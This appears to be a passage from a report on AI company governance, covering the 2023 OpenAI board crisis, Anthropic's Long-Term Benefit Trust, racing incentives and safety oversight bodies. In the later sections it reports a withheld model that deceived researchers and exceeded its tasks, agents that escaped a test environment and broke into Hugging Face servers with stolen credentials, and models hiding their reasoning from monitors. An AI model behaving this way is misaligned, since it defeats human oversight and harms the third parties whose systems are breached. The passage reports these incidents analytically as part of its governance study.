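The people involved have since given different accounts. Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed Altman, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that he had not told it he owned OpenAI's startup fund. Ilya Sutskever, another of those directors, had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. He testified in October 2025, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that much of his evidence came from one colleague, Mira Murati.

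The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm concluded in March 2024 that the old board had lost trust in Altman, but that his conduct did not require his removal and that concerns about safety or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal. OpenAI did not publish the full report. By contrast, *Decisions about the future of AI shouldn't be made by "dark personalities"* (2023), published by the business school IMD around the time of Altman's return, linked the crisis to an internal argument about safety and speed.

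If drive was the problem, one would expect to find launches that Altman pushed through over the board's objections. Toner's story about ChatGPT is close to that, but a cautious executive can also withhold information from a board. Structure clearly mattered. The directors had no financial stake, as IMD notes. They had the legal power to dismiss OpenAI's leader, but they could not make anyone stay and work for his replacement. Many employees had money at stake because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. Competition made their threat to leave credible, since Microsoft had offered to hire them.

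OpenAI's board also had trouble justifying its dismissal of Sam Altman because it had no measurable failure, such as falling sales, to show people. The directors had only their own judgment that they could not trust him, and they did not persuade the staff.

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of the business and can replace them. At first, nearly the same people sat on both boards, so the foundation provided little outside check on the company.

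### "Dark" traits

Michael Watkins, the IMD professor who wrote about the crisis, blames the trouble on the kind of person who leads technology companies. He lists four "dark" traits that researchers have studied in chief executives: overconfident risk-taking, narcissism, Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people) and abusiveness. He says these traits can help an ordinary technology company win over investors and beat competitors, and the worst result there is a failed business. Watkins compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction, and points out that the US military screens the people it trusts with such weapons. He thinks leaders found to be making dark decisions should be barred from AI companies.

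This resembles the earlier argument that harm is a stronger reason than missing feedback to favor a skeptic. But Watkins offers no data on AI executives, and his worry about Altman rests partly on a magazine quotation about stockpiling guns and gas masks, which is weak evidence. Military screening is also for people who handle weapons under orders, whereas AI executives decide what to build.

Watkins includes a sample test, which he says only illustrates the criteria. One item is "I am a risk-taker", which a driven leader might well agree with. Another, in a section on anxiety, is "I worry a lot about making mistakes". A board that used such a test carelessly could reject a self-skeptical finalist as well as a reckless one.

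### Anthropic's trust

People who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021 and later gave an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, power over its board. The trust holds a special share with no economic value. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the share let the trust elect four of the seven directors, and the trustees choose their own successors. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) describes the trustees as independent of management and investors.

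The trust's power is easy to overstate. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, reports that the company's share-sale filing gives the trust no authority over strategy or daily management, but lets it give advice and choose the directors who supervise the managers. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, says the trust can also block major decisions, but that its terms are secret.

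Directors elected by the trust have not always held even a majority of the board. When loops described the board in early October 2026, one of the trust's four seats was empty, which left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

Other people may be able to overrule the trust. Before the filing, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that a large enough majority of stockholders could apparently change or abolish the trust. Anthropic went public in November 2026 under a plan that gives its seven founders 50.1% of the votes on general matters. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The trust should gain influence as the founders leave.

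Anthropic has also given management a role in choosing directors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, says that because the trust controls most of the board, stock exchange rules exempt Anthropic from having an independent nominating committee. Anthropic used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario's sister, on the committee.

Anthropic's announcements give some idea of what it looks for in a trustee. When the astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joined the trust in October 2026, Kahn reports, Daniela Amodei praised him for following the evidence "even when it went against the prevailing wisdom of the field". That is close to self-skepticism, though someone can defy a whole field without doubting himself. The trust's chair, Neil Buddy Shah, stressed Stubbs's experience of leading large scientific projects. Earlier that year, when Anthropic announced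 that the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar would be a trustee, Shah said the trust needed leaders who understood geopolitics. Mowshowitz thinks the trust still looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety.

Cuéllar left the trust in August to become an Anthropic executive. There may be nothing wrong with that, but trustees who might later want a job at the company have a reason not to annoy its managers.

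There seems to be no public case of the trust removing a director or stopping a major decision. This could be because Anthropic's leaders never needed stopping, because the trust was too weak to stop them, or because it agreed with them. The political scientist Sarah Kreps told the Associated Press that the real test will come when the public benefit "becomes costly". Until then, the lack of known interventions is about as informative about the trust as ten years without a disaster was about the prevention program at the beginning of this report.

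### A model withheld

OpenAI made a costly choice of that kind in September 2026. It confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. In internal tests, the model had ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

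OpenAI's decision to hold the model back counts against the simplest versions of two explanations. The company did not lack drive, since it had released three models that same month, and its rivals were moving just as fast. Its safety rules may have worked, which would support the explanation based on structure.

But a model that ignores instructions is also a bad product, so OpenAI might have withheld it to protect sales. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. A better test is whether OpenAI would withhold a model that customers loved and that endangered only other people. It would also help to know how many models came just as close to the bar and passed, because outsiders hear about a cancelled launch but do not know which other launches a more cautious company would have cancelled.

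### Three dismissals

Days later, the press reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The dispute began in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate.

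In ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that he was told the problem was how he had done it. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. According to the researchers' letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from what he shared.

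The three fired researchers wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, which Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) names as the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. The researchers worried that the way OpenAI had talked about the dismissals would make their former colleagues afraid to disagree.

An impatient leader might get rid of people who slow the company down. A company with weak oversight might let managers dismiss safety staff without asking any of those three bodies. A company with close rivals might enforce secrecy harshly because a leak could help those rivals. And a company with none of these problems might dismiss people who had broken an important rule. The public facts fit all four explanations. Choosing between them would require knowing what the researchers shared, and whether OpenAI has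 dismissed other people for similar breaches unrelated to safety.

Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they may make OpenAI's staff less willing to warn of mistakes, because employees who don't know who was right can still decide that it is safer to keep quiet.

### Leaving, staying and racing

Some employees chose to leave. BNN Bloomberg's *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026) reports that a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic quit the industry in September, accusing the two companies of "playing with our lives". The same month, Benton wrote in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that competition "pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety". Benton thought it was partly luck that Anthropic had not had an incident as severe as the Hugging Face break-in.

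Competition could indeed produce this behavior whoever was in charge. Suppose two companies each decide whether to spend six months on extra safety work. If both wait or both rush, each earns 50. If only one rushes, it earns 80 and the other earns 20. Each company that rushes adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that would cost each of them 200. One company's expected result is then:

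| | Rival waits | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | 50 | 0 |
| Company rushes | 60 | 10 |

Rushing is better for the company whatever its rival does, so both rush and end up with 10 instead of 50. A perfectly calibrated leader who cared only about the company would also rush.

The leader's judgment matters again when the danger is greater. Rushing always gains an extra 30, but its expected loss is 200 times the risk it adds, so it is worse than waiting once the added risk is above 15 percentage points. If the true added risk is 20 points, a calibrated leader waits even if the rival rushes, but an overconfident leader who estimates it at 10 rushes. A leader who also counted the harm to everyone else would wait at a much lower risk than either.

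The companies' own statements are consistent with this. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will not slow down alone and will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve itself. Altman has praised a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist to limit the whole industry. Both companies may be sincere, but a leader who simply wanted to go fast could say the same things, because calling for everyone to slow down hardly constrains a company while nobody is slowing down.

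In an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, grants that shareholders, profit and the AI race put real constraints on chief executives. But he argues that they still have a choice and are not acting as if they believe they do.

Bengio advises safety-minded employees to leave, though he acknowledges that insiders have far more information and resources than the public, which is a good reason to stay. Another reason is that departures can reduce the share of employees who would object to a dangerous release. If 200 of a company's 1,000 employees would object and half of them leave, that share falls from 20% to about 11%. The departures are worth it only if those people can do more good elsewhere, or if losing them slows the company down.

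By November, many of the employees who stayed had also lost confidence that the companies could safely release their strongest internal models, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models altogether. Several said that executives were out of touch with the danger, and those with direct knowledge feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

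OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. It also said it had already delayed one recent model's training in order to improve security.

Mills's sources also said that the most advanced models sometimes hid or misrepresented their reasoning to satisfy the people monitoring them. If so, safety tests are becoming less reliable as the models improve. The leaders of these companies would then have less feedback about safety just when their decisions matter most, but could still measure sales as accurately as before.

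### Safety nonprofits

METR can count its reports, but it cannot tell whether its August 2026 report on the Hugging Face break-in made another break-in less likely. It also needs AI companies to give it access and their employees to talk to it. If the dismissals at OpenAI make people more guarded, METR's next investigation may find less, and readers of the resulting report would not know what was missing.

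Many such groups have never had to choose a leader, because a founder took the job. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI, started METR. Bengio founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that is trying to build AI that is safe by design.

Bengio has publicly admitted his own bias, as a self-skeptical leader should. He writes that for years he fell into "motivated reasoning" and played down his colleagues' warnings because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He changed his mind only when ChatGPT came out. A director whose mistakes stay hidden may never get such dramatic and visible evidence.

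He now says he has "never been more confident" that humanity is on a path to AI that stays under human control. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work. This shows that both governments found the plan convincing, but it is not evidence that the plan will work.

An ambitious director of a nonprofit like METR might soften a report to win more work, and a cautious one might do so to keep the access the nonprofit depends on. A rival evaluator with lower standards could put pressure on either. There is no sign that such a nonprofit has softened a report, but outsiders would have trouble noticing if one did.

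### Government institutes

Government AI bodies can count the models they evaluate and the companies that accept their rules, but not the harm they prevent. Politicians or senior officials in Britain, the United States and the European Union chose quite different people as the first heads of these bodies.

In June 2023, the British prime minister and technology secretary picked Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute. He had recently published an essay warning against a race to build "God-like" AI. The institute's first director, Oliver Ilott, was a civil servant, so an outsider who had started companies worked with an official who knew how government worked, somewhat like the pairs of leaders discussed earlier. In 2024, the US commerce secretary chose Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser, to run the body now called the Center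 for AI Standards and Innovation. The European Commission chose Lucilla Sioli, who had worked there for many years, to run its AI Office.

Published hiring criteria include little about self-doubt. The British civil service assesses candidates for many jobs on nine behaviors, one of which, "Delivering at Pace", is a fair description of drive. Two others, "Making Effective Decisions" and "Changing and Improving", could include self-skepticism, but none of the nine is specifically about looking for flaws in one's own plan.

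The heads of these bodies may have less influence over direction than a company's founder does. In 2025 the British and American governments both removed "safety" from their institutes' names and put more emphasis on national security. Ministers made those changes, partly to attract AI companies and keep up with other countries, so we can't tell from them whether the directors were driven or skeptical.

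### Why so few cases cannot settle it

Even if every case favored the same explanation, that would not prove much. Suppose the three explanations start out equally likely, and each of five events is 60% likely if competition is the main cause and 50% likely under either of the others. If the events are independent, the probability that competition is the main cause rises from 33% to 55%. But most of these events come from two companies in the same few months. If the five events carry only as much information as two independent ones, the probability rises to only 42%.

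Most of what is known also comes from people with something at stake. OpenAI has a reputation to protect, and so do the researchers it dismissed. Bengio is recruiting for LawZero, and Benton was about to join METR when the resignation essay appeared. Mills's sources were mostly anonymous, and employees who were content had less reason to talk to a reporter. Their accounts may still be true, but each party chose what to include.

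The record also includes only cases that made news, so it omits chief executives who quietly dropped a risky project after a colleague objected. It also omits leaders who decided early not to race, because their companies never reached the frontier. So even if competition explains how these companies behave, it may do so partly by selecting driven people to lead them, in which case drive and competition are not really rival explanations.

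A change of leader at one of these companies, while its rules and rivals stayed the same, would be more informative. OpenAI briefly made such a change in November 2023. Its interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, had written two months earlier that he favored slowing down AI development, but he held the job for only a few days.
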